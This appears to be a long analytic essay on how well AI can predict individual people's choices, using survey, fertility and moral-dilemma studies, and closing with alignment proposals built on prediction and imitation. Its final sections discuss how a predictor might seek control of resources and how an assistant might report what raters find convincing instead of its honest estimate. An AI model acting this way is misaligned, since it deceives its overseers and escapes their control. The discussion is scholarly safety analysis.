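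AI assistants that store information about their users may come closest to modelling one person in depth. ChatGPT, for example, can draw on earlier conversations. An assistant saves a user time if it can write emails the way she likes, and over several years it might collect far more information about her than any interview could.

However, the assistant earns money by being useful to Ruth. If she asks for advice about the invoices, it succeeds when she finds the advice helpful, whether or not it could have predicted what she did next. It may never receive any information about what she did. To turn these conversations into data about actual choices, its developer would have to ask users what they did and train on their answers, and many users would probably object.

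### Can developers avoid modelling people?

Some alignment researchers would like powerful AI systems to learn less about people. They worry that a system with a good model of people could manipulate them more easily, and that it may be very hard to detect this manipulation from the system's internal workings. They have considered restricting powerful systems to science and engineering. At least some scientific work doesn't require a model of people. AlphaFold, for example, predicts the shapes of proteins without one.

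Others doubt that developers could long resist building systems that predict people. Many useful tasks involve people, and having people rate a system's work is much easier than writing down exactly what counts as good work. If the raters also judge how the system reached its answer, the system will learn something about how the raters think, even when the task is physics. On this view, developers will end up with systems that predict people even if they never set out to build them.

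This seems right about people in general, and it supports the idea that better predictions come partly as a side effect. It is much weaker evidence that AI will learn to predict particular individuals. A system can learn what raters tend to approve of without being able to tell one rater from another, and training on their approval can make it worse at predicting what people do. Sales and marketing require more knowledge of people than physics does, but even a very good sales system may work mainly by finding arguments that persuade most customers.

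### Which tasks get solved

The relaxed argument also needs its third premise, that tasks with a clear target, data and incentives tend to get solved as models grow. Mathematics is a strong recent example. When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them. The technology outlet QbitAI reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6%. (Epoch AI had corrected the set in the meantime, so the two scores are not strictly comparable.)

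Political persuasion at first looked like the opposite case. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) measured how much messages written by 24 models of different sizes changed people's views. The largest models were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size. Much of their small advantage seemed to come from staying on topic and writing coherently, which the best models already did almost perfectly.

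Increasing model size had stopped improving persuasion much, but training models directly to persuade still helped. In a later study of conversations, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues found that this training made models up to 51% more persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the individual helped much less. By June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues had reported that AI systems could out-persuade champion debaters.

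Part of the difference between the two tasks is how much work it takes to check an answer. Software can check the answer to a suitable mathematics problem almost instantly, so developers can train models on enormous numbers of these problems. To check whether a message persuades, researchers have to show it to many people and measure a small change in their opinions. Models became much more persuasive once researchers collected that data and trained them on it.

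Click prediction fits this account less well. Companies have worked on it for many years with a lot of money at stake, and they have vast amounts of data, can train models directly on the task and can check predictions instantly. Yet LinkedIn's figures suggest steady improvement in small steps. A likely reason is that a mathematics problem contains everything needed to work out its answer, whereas Ruth's next click may depend on whether her phone rings.

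| Task | How developers can check an answer | Data for direct training | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research-level mathematics | Instantly, with software | Plentiful | From about 5% to 97.6% in 14 months |
| A user's next click | Instantly, from logs | Plentiful | Small, steady gains |
| Political persuasion | By testing messages on people | Costly, but researchers can collect it | Little from size, much from direct training |
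| Survey totals | By polling people | Plentiful for popular questions | Good on popular questions, often poor on new ones |
| What Ruth would do about the fraud | Only if it happens and someone records it | Almost none | Nobody has tested it |

A research group could collect the missing data by building twins of 10,000 employees, recording a forecast for each, and waiting to see who discovers a fraud and what they do. If one employee in 200 discovered a fraud each year (an invented figure), the group would have about 50 decisions after a year, provided all 50 people were honest about what they had done. That might be enough for a first test of whether the forecasts beat a simple guess, but it is far too little to train on. It's also hard to see which of today's products would earn enough to fund the study.

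## Which errors would a larger model not remove?

Suppose a research group did collect thousands of real decisions about fraud and trained a model that learned everything it could from them. However large the model was, it would still sometimes be wrong about Ruth, because her record leaves things out and what she does may depend on events that haven't happened yet.

### Three parts of the error

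Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, split the expected squared error of a forecast into two parts:

E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(f(X) − E(Y | X))²]

Here X is the person's record, f(X) is the forecast, and Y is the outcome, which for Ruth is 1 if she reports the fraud and 0 if she doesn't. The last term is the learning error, which is how far the forecast is from the average outcome among people with identical records. A better model can reduce this error. The term before it is the irreducible error, which is how much outcomes vary among people with identical records.

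Some of the irreducible error comes from facts about the person that somebody could have recorded but didn't. The rest is variation that nobody could have predicted from any information available at the time. The reducible error comes from poor use of the record.

In the firm with 100 employees, 18 of the 40 who have complained to management would report the fraud, and so would 12 of the other 60. The true shares are therefore 45% and 20%. Suppose a model instead gives past complainers a 60% chance of reporting and everyone else 10%.

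Suppose also that nobody recorded whether each employee trusts the manager they would have to tell. Among past complainers, 16 of the 20 who trust the manager would report, but only 2 of the 20 who don't. Among the others, 10 of the 20 who trust the manager would report, and 2 of the 40 who don't.

| Forecaster | Average squared error | Reduction from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| The model as it is | 0.210 | – |
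| A perfect model with the same record | 0.195 | 0.015 |
| A perfect model that is also told who trusts the manager | 0.119 | 0.076 |
| Someone who can see the future | 0 | 0.119 |

Perfecting the model removes only 7% of the error. Asking about trust in the manager removes another 36%. The other 57% remains because employees with the same history of complaints and the same level of trust still don't all do the same thing. These numbers are invented, and a real firm's could be very different.

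The boundary between missing information and unpredictable variation also moves over time. *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* (2024) objects to treating "irreducible" error as fixed, because research keeps eliminating some kinds of error, at different rates.

### The Fragile Families Challenge

*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the Fragile Families Challenge, the best-known attempt to find out how well better methods can predict from a rich record. The challenge used a study that had followed thousands of children born in large American cities around 2000. Researchers had interviewed the parents, tested the children at home, and later surveyed the children and their teachers.

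The organisers gave teams 12,942 variables about each of 4,242 families, collected between the child's birth and age 9. For half of the families, they also provided six outcomes from when the child was 15: the child's school grades and perseverance, whether the family had been evicted or had struggled to afford basic things, and whether the main caregiver had been laid off or had taken part in job training. The teams had to predict these outcomes for the other families, and 160 teams submitted valid predictions.

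The score was R², which is 1 minus the model's squared error divided by the squared error from predicting the average for everyone. Perfect predictions score 1 and predicting the average scores 0. The best scores were about 0.2 for grades and hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) reports a best score of 0.03 for layoffs. A regression with just four variables did almost as well as the best submissions. The variables were the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education at the child's birth, plus an earlier measure of the outcome or of something close to it.

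A low R² does not show which part of the error caused it. In the firm, even a perfect model using the existing record would have an R² of only 0.07.

The teams used many different methods but made similar predictions. Even the two most different submissions were closer to each other than the best submission was to the truth. This suggests that the choice of method was not the main problem, but it does not prove that the learning error was small. All the teams learned from the same 2,121 families, with about six times as many variables as families, so they may all have missed the same patterns.

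In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) used data from the same study to predict 484 outcomes, with up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03, and the median improvement over a regression with a single variable was 0.01. For 31% of outcomes, the selected model did no better than predicting the average. The models used conventional machine learning, so the results don't rule out better predictions from newer methods.

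Cantrell and colleagues also found that outcomes combining several questions were easier to predict, with a median R² of 0.06, compared with 0.02 for other outcomes. They had expected this because accidents that affect single answers tend to cancel out when the answers are combined. Similarly, how often Ruth speaks up in general is probably easier to predict than whether she will report this particular fraud.

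### What the records left out

To find out why the predictions failed, Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families. They deliberately included many children whose grades were much higher or lower than the best model had predicted.

Some children's lives changed after the record ended at age 9. The father of a girl the researchers call Bella died, her mother became depressed, and Bella began to struggle at school. A boy called Charles attended an online school and usually worked upstairs, where his parents could see him. In the term when the researchers asked about his grades, he was working in the basement and often playing video games. The model had predicted a grade average of 3.15 on a scale from 1 to 4, but his was 1.75. His mother then banned him from working downstairs, and his grades recovered.

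In other cases, the important facts existed before age 9 but the surveys had missed them. Lola's mother was involved in illegal activities, but an elderly neighbour got Lola ready for school every morning and her grandparents helped her get into a better school. She averaged 3.75, against a prediction of 3.04. Hennessey had said in the survey that she was "not very close" to her mother, the most negative answer available. In fact they fought physically, and her mother sometimes threw her out of the house. Her average was 1.25, against a prediction of 2.71.

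A larger model could not have predicted from data ending at age 9 that Charles would spend one term in the basement. Better questions might have helped with Lola and Hennessey, but the interviews didn't reveal a short list of questions that would have helped with most of the children.

Adding many survey questions makes learning harder. Lundberg and colleagues calculate that with only 1,000 variables, a model must estimate 500,500 effects to cover each variable and every pair, and long-running surveys rarely follow more than a few thousand people. Larger language models could plausibly help here because they don't have to learn everything about people from the survey. They were also trained on a great deal of text about people, including children who fight with their parents.

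The interviews are limited because they explain events after they happened. Many children who lose a parent keep their grades up, so a model given the information that Bella's father had died would still not have predicted her grades with confidence.

The Challenge probably also makes people look harder to predict than they are in this report's task. Being laid off, for example, is mostly somebody else's decision. The teams also had to forecast, in effect, which situations the children would be in at 15, whereas a question about Ruth describes the situation. That removes some of the uncertainty about future events, but not all of it, because the description will leave out details and Ruth may have changed since her record ended.

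### Who will have a child?

Having a child is closer to a choice, though chance plays a large part. In *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026), 147 researchers tried to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023, using data up to 2020.

The government's registers covered the whole population's families, incomes, education and housing, and provided training data on about 4 million people. A survey included only 987 people whose outcomes were known, but it had also asked about their health, values, relationships and plans for children.

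The score, F1, combines precision and recall. Of the people the best survey model predicted would have a child, 91% did (precision), and the model identified 66% of those who had one (recall). F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is about 0.76 for this model. The best register model had 55% precision and 64% recall, for an F1 of 0.59.

The survey model led partly because more of its participants had children, which makes a high F1 easier to reach. When Sivak and colleagues corrected for this, the survey model's score fell to 0.63, with a margin of error that included 0.59. But when they tested both models on the same people, the survey model still had the lower squared error. Answers to the right questions from a few hundred people were at least as useful as data on millions of people who hadn't answered them.

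The most useful question was whether people intended to have a child, and when. A simple model with only this information scored 0.64, and just 38% of the submitted survey models beat it. The comparison slightly favoured the submitted models, because teams could choose how likely a birth had to be before they predicted one. Several chose the cut-off that gave the best F1, while the simple model used a fixed 50%.

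Newer kinds of model did not help. One team trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, on sequences of life events. Another trained a language model on written descriptions of people's lives. Both scored 0.57, slightly less than the 0.59 from decision trees, an older method. Research on the idea continues, and *LifeSentence* (2026) similarly trains a language model on life events from long-running surveys. Adding more people to the training data also brought the register model only marginal gains beyond about 100,000. These results are stronger evidence than the Fragile Families Challenge provided that the main limit was the record.

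Sivak and colleagues also estimated how much of the error came from chance. They simulated a population in which everyone either wanted a child within three years or didn't, never changed their mind, and acted accordingly. Chance affected only how long couples took to conceive, whether pregnancies survived, and whether contraception failed. The best possible F1 for the survey was 0.94 if contraceptive failure caused 1% of births, and 0.86 if it caused 17%, the estimated share of Dutch births that are unplanned.

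The best survey model's F1 score was 0.24 short of perfect, so these kinds of chance would account for between a quarter and somewhat more than half of the shortfall. This is only a rough guide, because an F1 shortfall can't be divided exactly among its causes. The rest came from missing information, poor use of the record, and kinds of chance that the simulation left out, such as couples separating.

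### Why daily movement is easier

Some behaviour is much more predictable. In *Limits of Predictability in Human Mobility* (2010), Song and colleagues concluded that people's daily movements are highly predictable from where they have been. Ruth's phone would show that she is nearly always in the office at 11am on Tuesdays, so a model could predict with some confidence that she will be there next Tuesday.

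Lundberg and colleagues say prediction is easier when an outcome closely follows its own past values and when little time passes between the record and the outcome. Daily movement meets both conditions. Past values also seem to explain some of the highest scores in the Fragile Families data. Cantrell and colleagues reached an R² of 0.63 for whether a child's main caregiver was married to the other biological parent, and 0.53 for household income. Both tend to change slowly, and the data included earlier answers about both.

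When behaviour is this regular, a simple rule such as "she will be where she was last Tuesday" can do well, so a high score is weak evidence that a model understands the person. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025), a review, warns of a similar problem in forecasting scientists' careers. Researchers often predict running totals, such as measures based on citations of a scientist's work. In one test, models predicted these totals about as well after researchers had removed all the real structure from the data as before.

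So Ruth's employer might be able to predict exactly where she will be when she opens the fake invoices, but have little idea what she will do about them.

### How accuracy grows with information about the person

Twins improve with more information, as they should if missing information is the main problem, but the gains shrink. In Peng and colleagues' study, 14 demographic facts raised the correlation across people more than several hundred further answers did.

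Kinzinger and Hartmann also found smaller gains from the last quarter of the answers, but that quarter covered the questions on which people differed least. The order in which they added the answers therefore partly explains the smaller gains, which don't show that several hundred new and more relevant questions would add little.

The curve could also flatten because the model makes poor use of the information it has. *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (2026) provides some evidence of this. It sorted each Twin-2K-500 participant's answers into a profile with sections on their background, how they approach choices, and what they value, and compared this with an unstructured profile. The structured profile gave more accurate predictions overall with one of the two models tested, and on questions about prices with both. The two profiles were the same length, so the organisation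 of the information seems to have mattered.

*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* reports an even clearer test. The researchers gave four models a person's actual scores on five personality traits and asked them to fill in the personality questionnaire as that person, so the models had almost all the information they needed. Yet the three smaller ones, with 7 or 8 billion weights, often gave answers too close to the average for people with extreme scores. GPT-4, which is presumably much larger, did best, but was clearly convincing on only two of the five traits. Larger models should be able to avoid this kind of error, and current ones may already avoid much of it.

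The analysis of survey answers by Ahn and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much error a better model could remove. Stable differences that the twins missed made up about 56% of the variation between people. A larger model could explain more of that 56%, but only the part that can be predicted from a person's other answers, and nobody has yet measured how large that part is. In the longitudinal forecasts by Ziems and colleagues, accuracy improved slowly with scale, and some of the error may likewise come from things that can't be inferred from the earlier answers.

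### Would it help to record everything?

A device that recorded a person's speech, location and physiology all day would supply some of what surveys miss. It would have captured Hennessey's fights with her mother and Lola's mornings with the neighbour. It might also capture how Ruth talks to her manager, which could reveal whether she trusts him. Physiological and genetic data might predict part of what Sivak and colleagues counted as chance, because some couples conceive more easily than others for reasons doctors could measure.

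Continuous recording would also keep the record up to date. A model with access to Charles's location could have lowered its forecast in the week he moved to the basement.

But a large record can lack the most useful facts. The Dutch registers covered decades of people's lives, yet predictions from them were no better than predictions from a survey that included questions about people's plans. Speech would reveal some plans, though only those people talk about. And if Gwern is right that daily life rarely contains anything unusual, Ruth's recording may include nothing about fraud.

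No recording contains future events. If the firm needs a forecast in March, the model can't use a conversation that Ruth will have in June. It could make a better forecast in June, but by then the firm may already have decided whether to put her in charge of the invoices. This limit would remain even with a perfect model and a complete recording.

Changing preferences are another problem. In the Dutch simulation, people's intentions never changed, so its estimates of the best possible score were probably too optimistic. In the real survey, 12 of 337 partnered women who didn't expect another child had one within three years. Some may have changed their minds, and others may have become pregnant by accident.

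Suppose Ruth would report her colleague if she felt confident that day and stay quiet if she felt tired. A recording could show how she feels today, but not how she will feel on the day she finds the invoices. She might also be so undecided that she could go either way even in identical circumstances. The best possible forecast would then be about a 50% chance that she reports her colleague, and no further recording or larger model could improve on it.

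## Can a prediction be trusted when the situation never happens?

If Ruth never comes across a fraud, nobody will find out whether a forecast about her was right. Her employer could ask what she would do and score the forecast against her answer, but that helps only if people's answers are a good guide to what they do. Researchers have tested this by putting some people in a difficult situation and asking others to imagine it.

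### Money or someone else's pain

FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012), in *What we say and what we do*, gave 20 volunteers £20 each and the same choice 20 times. Each time, another person was about to receive a painful electric shock. The volunteer could pay up to £1 to weaken it, and the full £1 cancelled it. At the end, a random draw would multiply the remaining money by up to ten, so a volunteer could leave with as much as £200. The volunteers had met the other person and felt a mild shock themselves. After each choice they watched the person's hand on what they believed was a live video. (The other person was working with the researchers, who had recorded the videos beforehand.)

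Another 26 people read a short description of the situation and said what they would do. On average, they said they would keep £1.53, while the people who faced the real choice kept £12.52. Only 7% of the readers said they would keep any money, but everyone who faced the real choice kept some.

The format may explain part of the gap. The readers answered one question about whether to spend or keep the money, while the others made 20 small decisions and could keep a little each time. FeldmanHall and colleagues also told the real group that the study was about economic decisions, which may have made keeping the money seem more acceptable. But these differences seem unlikely to account for an eightfold gap.

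The researchers then made the imagined version more realistic in steps. In the most realistic one, 15 people met the other person, felt the sample shock and went through all 20 choices, but with imaginary money and imaginary shocks. They kept about as much as the people in the real version. This suggests that stated choices can come close to actual ones if people experience enough of the situation, but the groups were so small that the researchers could easily have missed a true difference of £3. Doing the same for Ruth would also be hard. Her employer would have to put convincing fake invoices on her desk, and if she believed they were real, the employer would be observing her actual choice.

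Each person took part in only one version, so the experiment can't show whether the people who say they would keep more actually keep more. Whether they do matters more for predicting individuals than the average gap does. If everybody kept £11 more than they said they would, a model could add £11 to each answer and be right about everyone.

### Five mice or one

*Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (Bostyn, 2018) compared the same people's stated and actual choices. Students first rated ten imaginary dilemmas about harming one person to save several. One or two weeks later, 192 of them came to a laboratory and saw two cages, one holding five mice and the other holding one. They were told that the five mice would get a very painful shock after 20 seconds unless they pressed a button to send it to the single mouse instead. No mouse received a shock. Of these students, 16% did not press the button.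 Of another 83 students who only read a description of the mice, 34% said they would not press it.

People were more willing to step in for the five mice than the stated choices suggested, but much less willing to protect someone in the experiment with money. A correction learned from one of these situations would make predictions worse in the other.

Students' answers to the ten imaginary dilemmas predicted what they said they would do with imaginary mice. For each extra point of approval, on a five-point scale, for sacrificing one to save several, the odds that a student said they would press the button were 2.14 times as high. With real mice, the odds of pressing it were 1.35 times as high, which Bostyn could not distinguish from no effect. Questionnaires about empathy and antisocial traits did not predict the real choice either. Bostyn concludes that hypothetical dilemmas are of little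 use for predicting behaviour.

That conclusion seems too strong, because only about 30 students did nothing. The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval of about 0.7 to 2.7 for the real mice, which includes both 1 (no effect) and the 2.14 found for imaginary mice. Plunkett (2019) re-examined the data in a commentary and found a weak link, but agreed that studying hypothetical judgments can't replace studying real decisions.

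A larger experiment, reported in *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, used people instead of mice, and this time the shocks were real. The 794 participants decided whether to let two people receive painful shocks or redirect the pain to a third. Their answers to the usual imaginary dilemmas "moderately" predicted what they did. Bostyn calls the connection "only very modest" in *What a real-life ‘trolley problem’ reveals about morality*, an essay about what appears to be the same research. Stated choices therefore seem to give only a little information about what an individual will do.

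After seeing the people receive the shocks, the participants faced the same choice again. About a third switched, mainly to share out the pain more fairly. According to Bostyn, someone's first decision gave no information about their second. Both findings could be true. For example, if the same option got 79% of the choices in each round and each person's two choices were unrelated, about 67% of people (0.79² + 0.21²) would repeat their choice.

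This is a problem even for a predictor with a record of actual choices. Suppose Ruth reported a colleague five years ago and he lost his house as a result. A model might predict from this that she would report someone again, when his losing the house could be the reason she never does. Bostyn uses a similar example, in which someone thinks they should report a colleague's misconduct until they learn that the colleague could lose their job during a downturn.

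### What a model learns from answers

A model trained on stated choices learns to estimate the probability that she says she would report, given her record and a description of the situation. The firm wants the probability that she actually reports, given her record and the situation itself. More data and a larger network bring the model's estimates closer only to the first probability.

Suppose a model had learned perfectly how people answer the written version of the money experiment. It would give each volunteer in the real version a 7% chance of keeping any money. They all kept some, so its log loss would be −log(0.07) ≈ 2.66, compared with 0.69 for a coin flip.

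A few actual choices might be enough to correct the model, if the gap between what people say and what they do has a simple form. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, a critique of research on moral dilemmas, suggests that the result with the mice could be a response bias. On this view, people weigh the options the same way whether the mice are real or imaginary, but act more readily when the mice are real. The drop from 34% to 16% multiplies the odds of doing nothing by about 0.37. If the same shift applied to everyone, a student with a 60% chance of saying "I would do nothing" would have a 36% chance of doing nothing.

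The shift probably isn't the same for everyone. *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real* describes research on the "hot–cold empathy gap", in which calm people misjudge how they will choose when they are emotional. The size of Ruth's shift may therefore depend on how frightened or angry she gets. Nobody has enough data on real frauds to estimate even the average shift.

### Hiding whole kinds of situation

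We can still test a predictor indirectly, by checking how well it handles situations unlike those in its training data. Researchers often test a model on randomly chosen questions that they hid during training. If Ruth's record contains 40 answers about honesty at work and the researcher hides one, the model can probably infer it from the other 39. In a harder test, the researcher hides all 40 and trains the model on the rest of her record.

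The researcher can repeat this with other kinds of situations and see how accuracy falls as the hidden situations get further from the training data. The invented figures below show what the results might look like. The last column shows how far the model closes the gap between a simple guess and the best possible predictor.

| What the researcher hides | Example of a test question | Share of the gap closed |
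|---|---|---|
| Questions chosen at random | Would she correct an error on her expenses? | 60% |
| A whole topic | Would she cover for a colleague who is late? | 40% |
| Every choice with something at stake | Would she give up a bonus to avoid misleading a client? | 20% |
| Every actual choice | Did she return an overpayment? | 5% |

If the firm has never recorded what any employee did about a fraud, its forecast about Ruth is at least as far from the training data as the last row of the table. The firm should therefore expect a model like this to do little better than guess, however well it does in the first row. The decline might not continue smoothly, so the table is a reason for caution but can't give a precise estimate.

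The researcher should decide how to measure the distance between situations before seeing the results, because otherwise they may blame every failed prediction on distance. One option is to count what has changed, such as the topic, the stakes, and whether anyone is watching. Comparing the wording is easier but can be misleading, because adding "nobody will find out" could change what people do more than a completely different topic would.

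The firm should also check whether the model's confidence falls along with its accuracy. If predictions about distant situations made with 80% confidence are right only 55% of the time, the firm should treat an 80% forecast about Ruth as little better than a coin flip.

Some results look like parts of such a table. Most of Oh and Gobet's trained models no longer outperformed the best untrained one when the experiments were new, and Park and colleagues' twins predicted attitudes well but not choices in games with real money. Both results suggest that accuracy falls quickly with distance. However, the first compares models with each other, and the second compares very different tasks.

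### Patients who can no longer answer

In medicine, somebody may have to rely on such a prediction. In 2024, Earp and colleagues proposed a personalised patient preference predictor, an idea that Marchegiani criticises. It would be a language model that predicts an unconscious patient's choices from their own writing. In this case the situation has happened, but the patient can't say what they want.

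The obvious test of the predictor is whether it can predict what healthy people say they would want in various emergencies. The studies in which relatives were right about 68% of the time also used hypothetical situations. A predictor could beat relatives on this test and still be wrong about what people want once they are ill. Someone who says at 50 that she would never accept a feeding tube may feel differently at 75, when the alternative is death.

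A better test would use patients who are seriously ill but can still decide for themselves. A hospital could train the model on their records from before they became ill, then have it predict actual choices, such as whether each patient starts dialysis or agrees to another round of chemotherapy. The hospital could also leave whole kinds of illness out of the training data to see how quickly accuracy falls. Unconscious patients would still differ from everyone in the test, but by less than they differ from healthy people answering a questionnaire.

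Some unconscious patients recover, and researchers could ask them whether the prediction was right, but they can't ask the patients who died. Those who recover also know how things turned out, and someone who is glad to be alive may approve of a treatment they would have refused.

Doctors can't avoid the decision by waiting for better evidence, so the predictor can be useful without being very accurate, as long as it does better than the relatives or a general rule would. Patients could also say in advance how much weight they want doctors to give its predictions. This wouldn't make the predictions more accurate, but it would give doctors a reason to use them that doesn't depend entirely on accuracy.

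### Goals defined by what someone would conclude

Some alignment proposals depend on predicting an idealised choice. EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* describes an approach that specifies an AI's values indirectly, for example as whatever a rational agent would value under ideal conditions. *Indirect decision theory* expresses the idea as a formula:

U(w) = how good I would judge the world w to be, after an idealised process of reflection

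The AI would then choose the action with the highest expected U.

Suppose the building firm asks an AI to write its policy on reporting fraud, and defines the best policy as the one Ruth would choose after a year of undisturbed reflection. Ruth doesn't have to spend a year thinking, because the AI's task is to estimate what she would conclude. This approach is attractive because nobody has to write down everything that matters in a good policy, and the AI doesn't have to repeat the mistakes in Ruth's current opinions.

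Paul Christiano set out a version of this in *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012). As far as he knew, it was the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without caveats, though he did not consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

"A year of reflection" could mean many things. Ruth might reach one conclusion alone in a cottage and another after arguing with friends every evening. People's moral views also seem to depend partly on whose respect they want, so time away from her usual company might itself change her values. A model could in principle predict both conclusions, but the firm would still have to decide which to use.

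Choosing the option with the highest predicted score also tends to select one that the AI has overrated. Suppose the AI scores 100 policies that Ruth would judge equally good, and its estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of one point. The policy with the highest score will be overrated by about 2.5 points on average, because it is the one with the largest upward error. A better model would make smaller errors, but scoring more policies makes a large error more likely. The firm would eventually notice disappointing results from an ordinary prediction, but here it can never compare the estimate with what Ruth would have concluded.

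### When imitation is imperfect

An AI could avoid searching for the highest score by doing what Ruth would do. Christiano's *Against mimicry* discusses such a "copycat", which predicts its user's action and takes it. The main advantage is that a perfect copycat would never do anything its user wouldn't do. It wouldn't plot to take over the world, for example, unless the user would.

But a realistic imitator will be imperfect, and the closest imitation it can manage may be a terrible one. In Christiano's example, a person stacks some blocks in about three seconds and succeeds 95% of the time. The other 5% of the time, the blocks fall over. A robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock them over just as the person does, so knocking them over may be its closest imitation.

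Suppose the robot fails with probability f and otherwise stacks the blocks slowly, as the user wants. The person never stacks them slowly, so the robot and the person do the same thing only when both fail, which happens with probability 0.05 × f. This is highest when f = 1, so the robot matches the person most often by knocking over the blocks every time. Christiano notes that the robot would also choose to fail if its goal were to be as hard as possible to tell apart from the person.

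A model of Ruth's reflection could have the same problem. Suppose she usually reasons through difficult questions in a way the model can't reproduce, but occasionally gives up and says the answer is a matter of opinion. The model might imitate her most closely by always giving up, and each transcript would look like something she could have written.

Small errors could also build up over a long reflection. If each simulated hour had a 0.1% chance (an invented figure) of sending Ruth's thinking permanently in the wrong direction, the chance of completing 2,000 hours without such an error would be 0.999^2000, or about 14%. Real thinkers notice and correct some of their mistakes, and a good simulation might too, but someone would need to show that it does.

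Christiano thinks it makes sense to go back to maximising something, such as a rater's score for how well each action reproduces the intended behaviour. That would work for stacking blocks, because the rater can see that a slow stack is what the user wanted. It is much less clear how a rater could score the ninth month of Ruth's reflection.

### Learning to imitate one person

Wyeth's *Alignment as uploading with more steps* (2025) is more hopeful about imitation. It starts from the idea that a digital copy of someone's brain would probably care at least a little about the original person, and suggests there may be no other practical way to align an AI smarter than that person. If we can't scan a brain, Wyeth would train a model to predict one person's actions until it worked like a copy of them.

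The model would also receive recordings of the person's brain activity. If these came from the instant before Ruth acted, the model could read off a decision she had already made and learn little about how she makes decisions. Training would therefore use recordings from longer and longer before she acted, so that the model had to work out more of the thinking between the recording and the action.

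The recordings are also meant to answer an argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, that a system has to be smarter than a person to predict them. Running a copy of Ruth once produces one thing she might do. To give the probability of each thing she might do, a system would have to run the copy many times or find a shortcut. Training might therefore produce a more capable system that plays Ruth as an actress plays a part, and that system might stop behaving like her in a new situation. But if the recordings almost determine what Ruth does next, running the copy once is enough, and training is less likely to favour the more capable system.

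Wyeth would also start with an untrained network instead of a large existing model, so that the result would be unlikely to start out much smarter than Ruth. The plan is only a sketch, and Wyeth thinks the biggest obstacle is making sure the model has to predict only the person and not the world around them. That would require a very carefully controlled training environment.

### A year of reflection is also a year of learning

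Some researchers object that imitation can't reproduce what a person learns over months or years. They draw an analogy with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. If someone stopped AlphaZero when it was as good as a grandmaster, and trained an ordinary neural network on a complete record of how it got there, the network could probably learn to play like a grandmaster. But the critics don't believe the network could then keep improving without further training until it was far better than any human, because they think it would have copied what AlphaZero knew but not how AlphaZero learned.

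Ruth might likewise end her year understanding an argument that appears nowhere in her record, and the model would have to come to understand it too.

The reply is that people learn, so a good enough imitation of a person would also learn. Current models can already learn from a long prompt, and better methods might let them keep learning for much longer while still being trained only to imitate. One suggestion is that a language model learning Go, another board game that AlphaZero mastered, could write out possible moves, evaluate the results and train itself on its improved estimates. This would reproduce much of what AlphaZero does.

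The critics can accept that such a system would learn, but they worry that if it learns by pursuing a goal of its own, such as winning, it is no longer only imitating and may stop resembling the person it started from. The disagreement is about whether imitation alone can produce this kind of learning, and nobody has shown that it can over a year.

Researchers could test a modest version of the claim by training a model on everything someone wrote up to 2015 and asking it to predict what they thought in 2020. The most informative questions would be those on which the person changed their mind, because a model could do well on the others by predicting no change. If models can't predict ordinary changes of mind, we should not trust them to predict the results of ideal reflection. Success would be evidence for the idea, though people who spent those five years working and raising children are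 not a close match for someone who spent a year only thinking.

### Is imitation at least safe?

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter defend the more limited claim that an advanced AI trained to imitate people would probably not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would allow everyone to die if they did. An AI that did both would be imitating people extremely badly, which an advanced imitator should not do.

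They then answer six arguments to the contrary. One, which they attribute to Yudkowsky, is that a very good predictor has to decide what to think about, so part of it will pursue the goal of predicting accurately. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with control of the world's resources, so this part might try to take control of them.

Cohen and Hutter reply that this part of the system would have no reason to believe it could affect the world. Its choices have only ever affected the calculation it belongs to. A theory in which they affect nothing else explains everything it has observed, and is simpler than one in which they also affect the outside world. The system has to understand the outside world to predict people, but that doesn't mean it will see itself as able to act there.

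Another argument, from Christiano, is that a predictor might give significant weight to the hypothesis that distant intelligent beings are producing its data and will slip in a harmful "mistake" at a crucial moment. Christiano considers this possible but not likely. Cohen and Hutter answer that any such explanation also has to specify which world the beings are imitating and where in it the data comes from, so a theory that leaves out the beings is simpler and fits the data just as well.

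These replies are fairly persuasive about a system that imitates well. But Wyeth suspects that imitation with very large neural networks is not safe by default, because the networks may behave differently in situations unlike their training data. Wyeth also points out that Cohen and others have since written more pessimistically about this. Hiding whole kinds of situation is meant to reveal this same weakness.

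Avoiding extinction is also a much lower standard than predicting someone correctly. Christiano's robot would easily meet that standard by knocking over blocks. An imitation of Ruth could be harmless and still reach a conclusion about fraud that she would have rejected.

### Having a prediction and reporting it

Even if an AI has an excellent estimate of what Ruth would conclude after a year, the firm still has to get the AI to report it.

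A base model may answer a different question from the one the firm intended. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger et al., 2023) discusses models that predict what text would appear in given circumstances. If the firm writes "Ruth's conclusions after a year of reflection" and lets such a model continue, the model estimates what text would follow those words. A novelist, or another AI imitating Ruth, might well have written such a document. The model could therefore predict the text correctly, yet its output would be no guide to what Ruth would conclude.

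With an assistant, the problem is what developers reward. Two systems could have the same knowledge of Ruth, but one reports its best estimate of what she would conclude, while the other reports whatever the raters will find most convincing. Their answers differ only when the raters are wrong, so if the raters know the right answers to all the training questions, both systems give the same answers in training and receive the same rewards.

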